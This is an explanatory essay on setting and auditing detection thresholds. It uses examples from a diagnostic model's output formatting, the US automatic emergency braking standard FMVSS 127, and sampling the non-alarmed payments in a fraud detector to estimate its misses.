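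The purpose also determines whether a formatting error matters. In an example from Alkaeed, a model had to return its diagnosis under the label "answer". When the vocabulary was changed, it correctly diagnosed chronic lung disease but used the label "My answer is". A judge that reads for meaning would pass this reply, and a doctor reading it would not mind, but a hospital program that looks for the label "answer" would find nothing. When the sentences were reordered, the model instead diagnosed fluid in the lungs, which is an error under any marking scheme.

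### A car-safety standard that tests for both errors

Regulators have faced the same problem with automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras and radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver hasn't. A car that brakes too readily can be hit from behind. In 2024 the US road-safety agency, NHTSA, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 for new cars and light trucks. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises its requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h) and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically when a collision is imminent, at up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian.

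The standard also has two tests for false activation, described in 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. In one, the car approaches a steel plate lying flat on the road, like those that cover trenches during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two vehicles outside its path. A car could pass the collision tests by braking for everything, or the false-activation tests by never braking, but neither approach would pass both.

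Two scenes cover few of the situations that occur on the road. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, truck drivers have reported false braking caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. NHTSA has been investigating certain Freightliner trucks since 2023, after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present. The standard doesn't cover these heavy trucks, but the examples show how varied the causes can be. A car that brakes for nothing once every 100,000 miles could easily pass both tests, yet a million such cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would produce 100,000 false activations a year.

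High speeds make the two requirements harder to meet together. A car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop from 31 miles per hour but 48 metres from 62. At the higher speed it must start braking four times as far from the obstacle, when the sensors provide less information and the driver may still be about to steer around it. If the sensors don't improve, earlier braking means more false alarms.

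Carmakers make a similar complaint. Their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025 to overturn the standard, and its president says that unless the rule changes substantially, it will make cars brake unpredictably and frustrate drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. The group has an interest in a weaker rule. NHTSA had estimated that the standard would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, and any delay would postpone those benefits.

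On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests of 2025 models, which struggled at high speeds and in low light, and that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, though Land Line describes the extension as if it were already in force. The agency has also asked for comments on possible technical changes, and the carmakers' lawsuit is still pending.

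### Finding the misses after release

Once a system is in use, its operators usually learn about false alarms because someone investigates each alarm. Misses produce no alarm to investigate, so the operators may hear of a few through complaints or accidents, but they can't tell what share of all misses these are. Even a careful review of alarms can therefore measure only the system's precision, not its hit rate.

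Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 payments for fraud and raises 500 alarms. Investigators confirm fraud in 300 of them, so precision is 60%. The system may have caught nearly all the fraud or only a small part of it. To find out, the operators have to check some of the 999,500 payments that raised no alarm.

They pick 10,000 of these at random and find 3 cases of fraud, a rate of 0.03%. Applied to all the silent payments, that rate gives about 300 misses, so the estimated hit rate is

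300 / (300 + 300) = 50%.

With a count as small as three, another random sample might easily have contained one case or six. The standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which scales up to between 62 and 876 misses and a hit rate between roughly 25% and 83%. The audit shows that the system misses a substantial amount of fraud, but the count is too small to establish whether the system catches most of it.

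A larger sample narrows the range. If the operators checked 100,000 silent payments and found 30 cases, the interval would run from about 41% to 60%. Even if a random sample of n cases contains no misses, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding no misses in a sample of 10,000 silent payments would be compatible with up to 300 misses in total and a hit rate as low as 50%.

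Operators can learn more from the same number of checks by checking more of the payments that scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. But they also need a random sample of the low-scoring payments. If they check 5,000 of those and find no misses, almost 600 could remain among the roughly 980,000 others. These would be the worst kind, because lowering the threshold enough to catch them would cause an enormous number of false alarms.

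Auditors' mistakes matter a lot when events are this rare. If they wrongly label one harmless payment in 1,000 as fraud, a sample of 10,000 will contain about ten false misses along with the three real ones, and the estimated hit rate will fall from 50% to about 19%. A second person should therefore check every apparent miss. The first reviewer may also overlook fraud, which raises the estimated hit rate, and rechecking some of the payments marked harmless can show how often this happens.

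Testers can also insert known events and count how many the system flags. This is quick and gives a large sample, but it covers only the kinds of event the testers thought of. The planted solutions used to test agents are a similar method. Refusal benchmarks have the same limit, because they can show that a misuse filter blocks familiar requests but not how many unfamiliar ones it lets through.

### When to reset the threshold

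A threshold that was right at release can become wrong even if the system stays the same. The simplest cause is a change in the base rate. Suppose the fraud in the example falls from 600 payments in a million to 60, while the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. The system now catches 30 cases and still raises about 200 false alarms, so precision drops from 60% to 13%. If its scores were calibrated probabilities, a payment it rates at 50% would now have only about a 9% chance of being fraudulent. Under the cost rule, an alarm now requires evidence ten times as strong. The operators can raise the score threshold, or correct the probabilities for the new base rate and keep the old probability threshold.

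Changed inputs are harder to handle. A hospital may buy a new laboratory machine, or a bank may start serving a country where people pay in different ways. The scores for events and non-events may then overlap more than before, in which case no threshold will restore the earlier performance. Moving the threshold can limit the damage while developers fix the data or retrain the model. They should also repeat the paired tests after every change to the inputs or the model, because a threshold score of 20 may not mean the same thing in two versions of the model.

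The third reason is that people may adapt to the system. Some try to avoid the alarm by learning which behaviour it ignores. Others flood the system with harmless cases that look suspicious, so that reviewers run out of time or stop taking alarms seriously.

Three figures together help to tell these causes apart: the number of alarms, their precision, and the number of misses in a regular random sample of cases that raised no alarm. The table assumes that everything else stays the same.

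| What changed | Alarms | Precision | Misses in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real events became more common | More | Higher | More |
| Harmless cases began to score higher | More | Lower | Same |
| Real events began to score lower | Fewer | Lower | More |
| People avoid the alarm | Fewer | Lower | More |
| People flood the alarm | More | Lower | Same |

An operator who tracks only the number of alarms could mistake successful evasion for a fall in crime. The figures in the table also aren't enough to tell an accident from an attack, because evasion looks like a fault that lowers the scores of real events, and flooding looks like a fault that raises the scores of harmless cases, so someone has to examine the cases themselves. A detector such as CUSUM can pick up a lasting change in each figure, but the sample contains so few misses that detecting a change in them would take a long time.

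Operators facing a deliberate flood of alarms should usually group those that share a source or pattern, so that a thousand similar alarms need only one review, and limit how much of the reviewers' time any one source can use. Raising the threshold until reviewers can cope may be what the people behind the flood want, because their real activity could then pass below it. Against evasion, lowering the threshold helps only if the disguised cases still score higher than most harmless ones. Otherwise the system needs a kind of evidence that is harder to disguise. In both cases, operators should reserve some of the reviewers' time for the random sample of cases that raised no alarm, and protect that time when alarms surge, since that is when they most need to know what the system is missing.
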